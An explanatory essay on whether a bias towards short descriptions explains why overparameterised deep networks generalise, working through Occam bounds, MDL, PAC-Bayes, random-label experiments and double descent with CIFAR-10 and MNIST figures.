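# Do short descriptions explain why deep networks generalise?

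## What is the puzzle, and what would it take to explain it?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog", through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels that people have given to a collection of examples. A network generalises when it also gives the right answers on examples that were not used in training.

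Deep networks generalise well on many tasks, although most of them have enough weights to memorise their training examples. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why they do not go wrong more often, and Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, still find little consensus. One proposal is that training tends to end at functions with short descriptions, and that such functions predict well. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, with simplicity measured by the length of the description in bits.

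### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 and hold back 10,000 for testing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks with this split. The simplest has only one hidden layer, so it is barely deep, but it is enough to show the problem.

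Each cropped image is 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 2,352 numbers. Each of 512 hidden units multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units then compute weighted sums of the 512 results, and the class with the highest sum is the network's answer. Counting the constants, the network has 1,209,866 weights, or about 24 for every training image. A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised.

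Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels, and gradient descent works out, for each weight, which way a small change would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in that direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L the loss and η the step size. Zhang and colleagues used the stochastic version, which estimates the slope from a few images at a time. After many passes through the data, the network labelled 100% of the training images and 50.51% of the test images correctly. Guessing would score 10%. A small convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test.

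The training error of both networks is therefore zero, but what matters is the error on new images. To define that error precisely, learning theorists assume that all the labelled images, old and new, are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they are independent draws from one fixed source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say the puzzle does not depend on it. Under this assumption, the true error of a classifier h is P[h(X) ≠ Y], the probability that it mislabels the next draw. Nobody can compute the true error, because the source is unknown. The 10,000 test images provide an estimate, with a standard error of about half a percentage point for the plain network. The training images provide no such estimate, because the procedure picked the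 weights for their success on those images.

The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. It is about 49 percentage points for the plain network and 14 for the convolutional one. The plain network gets about half its answers wrong on new data, which is poor but far better than the usual warnings about excess flexibility suggest.

Those warnings come from cases like curve fitting. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through all of them, but it typically misses further points from the same source by a wide margin. This is overfitting. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematical treatment, limits the gap in terms of the number of examples and the capacity of the model class, meaning how flexibly the whole class can fit arbitrary labels. Large networks have such high capacity (Zhang and colleagues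 got theirs to fit even random labels) that the resulting limit guarantees nothing better than guessing. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical guarantees cover the worst possible source of data, and a learner can do well without a guarantee. The theory therefore leaves open whether large networks will generalise, though these are the cases people most want to understand.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the surprise is overdone, and uses polynomials to show why. He fits a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1, so higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. When the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, and higher-order terms come in only when they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, this model did as well as or better than a 2nd-order polynomial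 and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every size of training set. On this view, flexibility does no harm if it comes with a soft preference for simple solutions. That seems right, but Wilson wrote the penalty into the polynomial, whereas Zhang and colleagues had switched off all such devices when their plain network scored 50.51%, so any preference for simplicity there came from somewhere else.

### Why fitting the data leaves the choice open

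A program could store the 50,000 training images with their labels and answer "frog" to any other image. Its training error would be zero, so the training data would give no evidence against it, but its test error would be about 90%.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, study a case small enough that the possible functions can be counted. Each is a Boolean function that takes seven binary digits and returns a 0 or a 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a column of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such columns, roughly 3 × 10³⁸. Revealing the correct answers for 64 of the inputs leaves the other 64 answers free, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, still fit what was revealed.

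On any input outside the training set, exactly half of those functions return 1 and half return 0. A learner that picks among them at random will therefore be wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average, no better than if it had ignored the data. Only about 83 million of the 2⁶⁴ functions, or one in 220 billion, make six mistakes or fewer on the unseen inputs. More labels don't solve the problem. Even with 127 of the 128 inputs labelled, two functions remain, and they give different outputs on the last input.

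Networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 labels did better than chance when the function behind the labels was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Something other than the training data must have made them favour some of the 2⁶⁴ candidate functions over others. Whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. The image classifier has even more candidates, since there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the 10,000 test images. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most solutions that fit the training data of an overparameterised network do not generalise well, yet gradient-based training seems to find ones that do.

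### Long and short descriptions

The short-description proposal attributes a bias to networks that is easiest to define for strings of bits. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another records the tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, no program that prints this string is much shorter than the string itself, so one can do little better than a print command followed by all 10,000 bits.

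Most data that people care about lie between these extremes. Grünwald's intermediate example is a string with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. One can describe it by stating how many 1s it has and then its position in an ordered list of all the strings with that many 1s, which takes about 7,200 bits. The saving is modest, but it reflects a real regularity that one can use to predict the next bit better than by guessing. Grünwald therefore treats learning as compression, in the sense that the more one can shorten the data, the more one has learned about them.

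The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts, in a fixed programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, but for a string of a hundred bits or so, that constant can dominate the total. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but there is no general way to tell how far below that bound the true value lies. Researchers therefore use computable substitutes. Mingard and colleagues write each Boolean function as a string of its 128 outputs and apply a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files.

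A counting argument shows that few strings have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings that could describe them, so some have no shorter description, as *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) notes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper bound, which is that at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of n-bit strings have a complexity of n − k or less. For example, at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A learner that favours short descriptions therefore concentrates on a tiny share of the functions that fit.

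A trained network does not look like a short description. At 32 bits per weight, a common precision, the plain CIFAR-10 network takes up nearly 39 million bits, while the 50,000 training labels need only about 166,000 bits uncompressed. Stored this way, the network is about 230 times longer than the list of labels it reproduces. The function it computes could still have a much shorter description, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and a rounded weight often works as well as an exact one.

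### Three claims and a mechanism

Goldblum and colleagues set out the full proposal that real data have low complexity, that networks are also biased towards low complexity, and that networks therefore generalise. Each of these three claims could fail independently.

1. A function with a short description has an error on new data close to its error on the training data.
2. Trained networks compute functions with short descriptions.
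3. Functions with short descriptions fit real data well.

A short description ensures only that the gap between a classifier's training and test errors is small. A classifier that answers "frog" to every image has about the shortest description possible, and its training and test errors are both about 90%. For the error on new images to be low, some function with a short description must also label the images correctly. Whether such a function exists depends on the photographs and how people label them, and none would exist if the labels were random.

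Keeping the claims separate helps with a current dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and suspect that the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical ones relied on a theorem. Wilson holds that suitable theorems have existed for decades, in the form of bounds that assign each function a weight in advance and give better guarantees to functions with more weight. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weighting, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Both sides can be right, because the bounds hold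 for any data, and the assumption enters only with the claim that short functions fit real data. Batterman and Woodward also emphasise the role of the data. They argue that a preference for smooth functions works on photographs because brightness changes slowly across an object and sharply at its edges, so the preference alone does not explain why it works.

The claim that trained networks compute functions with short descriptions can also become empty. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Even a program that memorises the training set and answers "frog" to everything else is short in a language that has a single symbol for that program. The claim is informative only if we fix the language before looking at the network.

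Even if all three claims are true, it would still be odd that training ends at short functions, since the loss that gradient descent lowers measures fit, not length. A full explanation needs a mechanism. It might lie in the architecture, if random weights already tend to produce simple functions, or in the path that gradient descent takes. Or simple solutions may occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data, so that almost any search would find one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect some account in terms of compression to hold, but see a major open question in how architecture and training produce it. They also leave open which notion of complexity is right: Kolmogorov's, the size of a circuit, the magnitude of the weights, or something else. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*,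 are more guarded still and ask what notion of compression, "if any", explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

### Generalising at all, and generalising better

How much such an explanation should cover depends on the question. Mingard and colleagues' first-order question is why models with such high capacity generalise at all. The second-order question is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. In the CIFAR-10 example, the first-order question is why the plain network scores 50.51% when guessing scores 10%. The second-order question includes why the convolutional network scores 85.75% and why training it on randomly cropped copies of the images raises that to 89.31%.

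Mingard and colleagues address only the first-order question, and argue that a bias towards simple functions answers much of it. They expect other biases, some produced by the training algorithm, to matter for the rest. The 35-point difference in test error between the two networks is harder to explain. Both networks fit every training image and have similar numbers of weights, so neither training error nor size accounts for the difference. Description length might, but only if the network with the lower test error also has the shorter description; it is not enough for both descriptions to be short.

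## Why should a model with a short description generalise?

If a classifier has a short description, its true error is probably not much higher than its training error. This theorem holds for any source of data, as long as the examples are independent draws from that source. The proof combines a counting fact about codes with elementary probability.

### Short codewords are scarce

Suppose we fix a code that gives each classifier its own string of bits, or codeword. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends in a stream of bits. For four classifiers, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this rule. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. The codeword 10 rules out another quarter, and 110 and 111 rule out an eighth each, so no codeword is left for a fifth classifier.

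In general, a codeword of K bits uses up a share 2⁻ᴷ of the strings, and the shares cannot overlap. Writing K(h) for the length of the codeword of classifier h, we get the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−K(h)) ≤ 1

Therefore, at most 2ᵏ classifiers can have codewords of k bits or fewer. The lengths of computer programs also satisfy the inequality if each program marks its own end, so K(h) can be a Kolmogorov complexity.

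Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that the inequality also lets us treat lengths as probabilities. The weights P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1, so we can use them as a prior, a weighting of the classifiers that we fix before we see the training data. Conversely, any prior gives a code in which h takes −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up. A classifier with a weight of one in a thousand takes 10 bits, and one with a weight of one in a million takes 20.

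### From one classifier to all of them

Take a single classifier h, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Let R(h) be its true error and R̂(h) its training error on n examples. Each example is like a toss of a biased coin, so with many examples R̂(h) should be close to R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference:

P[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, the chance that the true error is at least one percentage point above the training error is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

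But training picks a classifier after looking at the data. Among a million classifiers, we can expect up to 45 to look better than they are by a point or more, and a search for low training error tends to find those. The usual remedy is the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total failure probability at or below δ, we can divide δ among the classifiers and require each one's failure probability to be at most its share. Equal shares don't work for an infinite list, since each share would be zero, so we give classifier h the share δ·2^(−K(h)). By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ.

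What remains is to find the margin ε that each classifier needs. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ·2^(−K(h)) and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Wilson calls this the countable hypothesis bound because it covers any collection of hypotheses that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Neural networks form such a collection because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. The bound holds for all the classifiers at once, so it holds for the one that training produces, whatever the training method.

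### How large is the penalty?

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits adds a penalty of about 0.08 to the training error. A 1,000-bit classifier with a training error of 10% therefore has a true error of at most about 18%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 bits the penalty is 0.26. A plain list of the training labels takes 166,000 bits, which pushes the penalty above 1. The bound is then vacuous, because no error can be higher than 1, so a program that merely stores the labels gets no guarantee.

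Guessing among ten classes has an error of 0.9, so once a model's description reaches about 117,000 bits, or 2.3 bits per training image, the bound is no better than guessing, even if the model fits the training data perfectly. The plain CIFAR-10 network, at nearly 39 million bits, has a penalty of about 16. The theorem is useful only with a much shorter description of the same function, or of one that behaves almost identically. This need not be the shortest possible description, since a longer one still gives a valid but looser bound.

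A classifier that makes no mistakes in training gets a better guarantee. If its true error is p, the chance that it labels all n examples correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). The same division of δ then gives

R(h) ≤ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is tighter than the general bound whenever it comes out below one half.

| Description length in bits | Penalty, any training error | Limit on true error, zero training error |
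|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.263 | 0.139 |
| 166,000 | 1.07 | 2.30 |

Raising the confidence level barely changes the bound. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the 1,000-bit penalty only from 0.083 to 0.084. Adding more candidate functions also has little effect. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that if all the members of a finite class have codewords of equal length, making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each. The theorem can therefore give a small penalty even when a network has far more weights than training examples. The penalty depends on the length of the codeword for the function that training returns, and the number of other functions the network could have computed matters only if it makes that codeword longer.

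### From Solomonoff to Occam algorithms

Weighting hypotheses by description length is older than the theorem. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed prior probabilities for sequences of symbols, based on the lengths of the programs that print them on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. In what is now called Solomonoff induction, every program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. Each observation eliminates the programs whose output contradicts it, and the remaining programs predict the next symbol by a weighted vote. No computer can do this exactly, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

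Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned description length into a practical criterion. The number of digits it takes to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes, so one can choose the model that makes this number smallest. According to Grünwald, Rissanen did not know of Solomonoff's work at the time and took his inspiration from Kolmogorov and from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The resulting principle is minimum description length (MDL), and its earliest version uses a code in two parts. One picks the hypothesis H that minimises

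L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data with its help. If H assigns probabilities to data, the second part is −log₂ P(D | H), so a better fit means a shorter code.

Suppose someone has the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and we want to send them the labels. We could send a 10,000-bit classifier that gets 10% of them wrong, followed by a list of corrections. Identifying the 5,000 misclassified images takes about 23,400 bits and giving their correct labels takes about 15,800, so the total is about 49,000 bits, compared with 166,000 for sending every label directly. A classifier that makes no mistakes would shorten the message only if it took fewer than about 49,000 bits.

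The hypothesis with the shortest two-part code doesn't always have the lowest error bound, though. The bound is 0.42 for the 30,000-bit classifier and 0.36 for the 10,000-bit classifier, despite the latter's mistakes. Grünwald also warns that the two-part version doesn't specify how to encode hypotheses, so the choice of H can become arbitrary. Later versions of MDL instead use a single code for a whole family of hypotheses.

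Computer scientists connected short hypotheses with a guarantee about prediction. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined a standard for learning algorithms that became known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The algorithm must reach a low error with high probability, and the number of examples and the computing time it needs may grow only polynomially. In *Occam's razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed that an algorithm meets this standard if it finds, in polynomial time, a hypothesis that fits all the observations and is nearly as short as possible.

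The proof does not require the hypothesis to be even nearly as short as possible. In the textbook version by Kearns and Vazirani (1994, chapter *Occam's Razor*), the length of the hypothesis may grow with the number of examples m, as long as it grows no faster than mᵝ for some β below 1. This helps because finding the shortest hypothesis is often computationally hard. But weaker compression requires more examples. To bring the error down to ε, the number of examples must grow roughly as (1/ε)^(1/(1−β)), which is the square of 1/ε when β is 0.5 and the tenth power when β is 0.9. The theorem does not apply to a lookup table of the training examples, because the table grows in proportion to m, which would make β equal to 1.

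### A distribution over models

A codeword for a network has to fix every weight to the last digit, even if many nearby settings would work just as well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester and others developed from the late 1990s, avoid paying for digits that don't matter. They apply to a distribution Q over models instead of a single model. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

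E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here P is the prior, and E_Q is the average over models h drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P by averaging ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. We must choose P before seeing the data, but we may choose Q afterwards.

If Q puts all its weight on a single classifier, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), or K(h) ln 2, which gives the earlier bound with a slightly larger constant. Suppose instead that 2^9,000 classifiers, each with a codeword of 10,000 bits, fit the data about equally well. If Q spreads its weight evenly over them, the divergence is only 1,000 × ln 2, and the penalty falls from 0.26 to about 0.08. Wilson's coding explanation is that if we don't care which of these classifiers we send, we can use the choice among them to send another message, and so get 9,000 of the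 bits back. However, the guarantee covers only the average error of classifiers drawn from Q, and a particular one could be worse.

### What the theorem requires

We must fix the code before we see the training data. Otherwise, we could give a one-bit codeword to a network that had merely memorised the labels, and the general formula would put its true error at no more than about 0.6% when it might be close to 90%. We can, however, prepare 1,024 codes in advance and use whichever turns out best, because identifying the one we used takes only 10 extra bits. The code can also build in anything that does not depend on the data, such as the network's architecture.

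The code does not have to match anyone's beliefs or favour the functions that training tends to return. Wilson notes that if training tends to return functions with long codewords, the bound becomes loose but remains true.

The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws from a source that does not change. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, consider this a safe assumption for handwritten digits collected from many people, but not for drug discovery, where chemists carefully choose which few compounds to test. Dependence can make a data set much smaller than it looks. If the 50,000 images were 5,000 photographs copied ten times each, the correct n would be 5,000, and the penalty for 1,000 bits would rise from 0.08 to 0.26. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so two classifiers can both have excellent guarantees and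 still disagree completely about inputs that this source rarely or never produces.

### What it leaves open

The theorem does not imply that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The proof doesn't even require the list to contain a true hypothesis. Grünwald defends the preference for simplicity as a strategy, and gives the example of noisy data that follow the curve y = eˣ, which is not a polynomial. On a finite interval, an MDL learner restricted to polynomials will choose a low degree when there is little data and higher degrees as more arrives, getting closer and closer to the curve. Every polynomial it chooses is false, and the early ones are too simple, but a more complicated one would probably have predicted worse with so little data.

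A complex hypothesis doesn't have to fail, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error, and the actual error can be much lower. The plain CIFAR-10 network has a penalty of 16 but still gets half of the test images right.

Finally, there may be no short hypothesis that fits. If the labels are random, any given classifier has a 10^(−50,000) chance of matching all 50,000. At most 2ᵏ classifiers have codewords of k bits or fewer, so the chance that one of them fits is at most 2ᵏ × 10^(−50,000), which is negligible until k is within a few bits of 166,000. A perfect fit therefore almost certainly takes about as many bits as listing the labels.

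### Scarcity, not simplicity

The proof relies only on there being few short descriptions, not on their being simple in any ordinary sense. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem, writing that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote the remark and agree with it in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025).

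Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, numbers all the rules for classifying the data and keeps only those whose numbers have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For n = 50,000, this leaves 5,133 rules. Most of them are enormous programs, but if one fits all the training data, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most about 0.02%, because so few rules were kept.

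These rules are arguably not complex, since "take rule number m^(m^m)" is itself a short description. We can avoid this objection by drawing 5,133 very long programs at random and publishing the list before collecting any data. Almost all of them will have high Kolmogorov complexity, but 13 bits are still enough to identify any one of them, so the guarantee is the same. In the theorem, "short" means only that we assigned the function one of the few short codewords in advance, and we could have chosen which functions get them by any criterion, including beauty.

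This clears up part of Wilson's dispute with Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn. The bound applies to an individual function, as Wilson holds, but it holds because few functions have codewords that short. That is a property of a class of functions, much as in the classical theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat Wilson's bound as essentially a version of a classical method that penalises larger classes more heavily.

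Is there any reason, then, to give the short codewords to simple functions? The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class, would learn just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because a function can have infinitely many, ever longer representations. Shalizi doubts that this reply is fair to Herrmann. Shalizi thinks Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once a representation is fixed, and that ordinary Occam algorithms need a fixed representation too.

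Their other reply seems stronger to me than the first, and it concerns the search for a hypothesis that fits.

A short random list of hypotheses will usually contain nothing that fits, and someone who knows nothing about the target has no way to choose a better list. But description lengths start at zero, so one can begin with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until something fits. The length at which this happens depends on the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other discrete quantity with a lowest value would work as well, and they regard the preference for simplicity as practical, not as evidence about the truth.

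## What do overparameterised networks do that seems to contradict this?

A search that tries short hypotheses first would take a very long time to fit labels with no pattern, because no short hypothesis fits them. Gradient descent on a deep network fits such labels perfectly, or nearly so, with little trouble. Networks far larger than they need to be to do this also often predict better than smaller ones. The theorem about short descriptions holds for any learner, so neither fact contradicts it. But both are hard to reconcile with older explanations of why learning works, and a third result casts doubt on whether trained networks have short descriptions.

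### Labels drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a class drawn at random, then retrained the same networks with the same settings. They did the same with Inception V3, a larger convolutional network, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help it on the test.

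| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

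Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to fit them sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier for networks to fit arbitrary labels to them. When they randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

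All the figures in the table come from training without regularisers, which discourage complicated fits. Zhang and colleagues tried three: randomly altered copies of the training images, a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Together they raised test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%. That is a large gain, but guessing would score 0.1%, so the network already generalised without them. On CIFAR-10, the plain network's test accuracy with weight decay was 50.39%, almost the same as without it. Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay, although a small version of another network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

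### Capacity and effective capacity

Classical theory limits the generalisation gap by showing that no function in the class can fit noise well. One way to measure this is Rademacher complexity. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Flip a fair coin to get a random label σᵢ for each of the n training inputs, find the function in the class H that agrees best with the flips, and average over many rounds of flipping:

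𝓡(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

If the class can fit every pattern of random labels, its Rademacher complexity is 1, and the resulting upper bound on the true error is at least 1, which is uninformative. The VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, a measure of how much one training example can affect the result of training, as an explanation. It does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for true and random ones.

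The results with random labels also rule out the explanation that networks generalise because their effective capacity, the size of the class of functions that training can reach, is small. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if this class were simple, the training error would be close to the true error whatever the labels. With random labels the true error is 90%, so the training error would also have to be about 90%, but it was close to zero. The networks can fit noise, so an inability to fit it cannot explain why they generalise.

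### Room for 166,000 bits

Description length avoids this problem because it is a property of a single function, and one network can compute functions with very different description lengths. A full list of random labels takes about 166,000 bits, at log₂ 10 or about 3.32 bits per label. That is only about 0.14 bits per weight of the plain network, so the network has ample room to memorise them. The same network can also answer "frog" to every input if we set all its weights to zero except the constant for that class. Capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on the description length of the function the network computes.

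After training on random labels, the function needs a long description. The plain network got about 330 of the random labels wrong. Listing the corrections would take about 3,900 bits, so describing the function almost certainly takes at least 162,000 bits. At that length, the bound from the previous section gives no guarantee, and the measured generalisation gap was 89 percentage points.

With true labels, the description can be much shorter. The earlier argument about classifiers with no training errors also limits how short it can be, because a function that fits every example but has a high error on new data cannot have had a short codeword. If we use the test scores in the table to estimate that error, the minimum is about 49,000 bits for the plain network and 11,000 for the convolutional one, with 95% confidence and under any code fixed in advance. These are only lower limits. The convolutional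 network's description could be less than a tenth as long as the list of labels, even though the same network can memorise random ones.

### Simple overall, intricate in detail

The random-label experiment leaves one way to explain generalisation by the capacity of the class, which is to count only the functions that training returns on data with genuine labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases where even this restricted class fails to explain generalisation. Most generalisation bounds for deep networks rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, every function in the class has a training error close to its true error.

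Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes. Each doubling of the training set cut the test error by about a quarter but raised existing generalisation bounds by about 60%. These bounds depend on the size of the weights or on how far they move from their starting values, and both grew with the amount of data. This happened when the networks trained on one image at a time, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

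Their simplest constructed case is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a few informative coordinates and far more noise coordinates than there are training examples. Training multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds the results to get the weights. The informative parts reinforce one another, while the noise parts add up to a sum specific to the training set. The noise in a new input is almost uncorrelated with that sum, so the classifier is nearly always right.

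Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while leaving the informative coordinates and the labels alone, produces a data set exactly as probable as the original. The classifier gets every example in it wrong, because the informative weights contribute 4 towards the right answer and the memorised noise contributes about 32 against it. A proof by uniform convergence may exclude a small share of data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function, and here each function has a different data set that misrepresents its error. Even the tightest such bound therefore allows an error close to 1 for classifiers that make almost no mistakes.

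This construction is also awkward for the claim that trained networks compute functions with short descriptions. Suppose the classifier's true error is 1%. A fixed classifier with that error gets all of m fresh examples wrong with probability 0.01ᵐ. As with random labels, there are so few short codewords that almost certainly no such classifier with a codeword much shorter than 6.6m bits gets all m wrong. Training nearly always returns a classifier that gets every example in its altered set wrong, so its codeword must be at least about 6.6 bits per example, even though the labels take only one bit each.

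If we set the noise weights to zero, we get a classifier that can be described with a few numbers and has both a low error and a good bound. It agrees with the original on almost every new input. But it is a different function, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no argument from uniform convergence can extend its guarantee to the original.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network got all of these points wrong. They conjecture that overparameterised networks in general learn a boundary that is simple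 on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

Both tasks are artificial, and the proof covers only bounds that limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these cases, but they do not rule out uniform convergence working for networks trained with weight decay. If their conjecture is right, anyone explaining generalisation by short descriptions will have to describe an approximation to the trained network and show separately that the two agree on new data.

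### Larger networks, lower error

If the number of weights determined how much a network overfits, adding weights to one that already fits its training data perfectly should make its predictions worse. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of increasing width, each with one hidden layer and trained without regularisers. On MNIST, with the images reduced to 100 pixels, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Adding more units could not improve the fit, but the test error kept falling.

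The 32-unit network has 3,520 weights, which take about 113,000 bits at 32 bits each. That is less than the 166,000 bits needed to list the labels of the 50,000 training images. The wider networks take more bits to store but predict better, so the stored size of a network is a poor guide to its error even where it gives a valid description.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks do better simply because they can come closer to the true rule. They trained a network with only 4 hidden units on the digits and changed every label to match its output, so that a very small network could reproduce the labels exactly. Wider networks still had lower test errors, even when 5% of the labels were randomised. The researchers concluded that training must keep some other kind of complexity low, perhaps the overall size of the weights, and that a wider network may contain solutions with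 less of this complexity.

### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as a model grows, a pattern they called double descent. The peak comes where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. In one experiment, they used 10,000 MNIST digits to train only the output weights of a model with N fixed random features. The error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. The error of an ordinary network trained on 4,000 digits peaked near 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), one for each pairing of a digit with a class.

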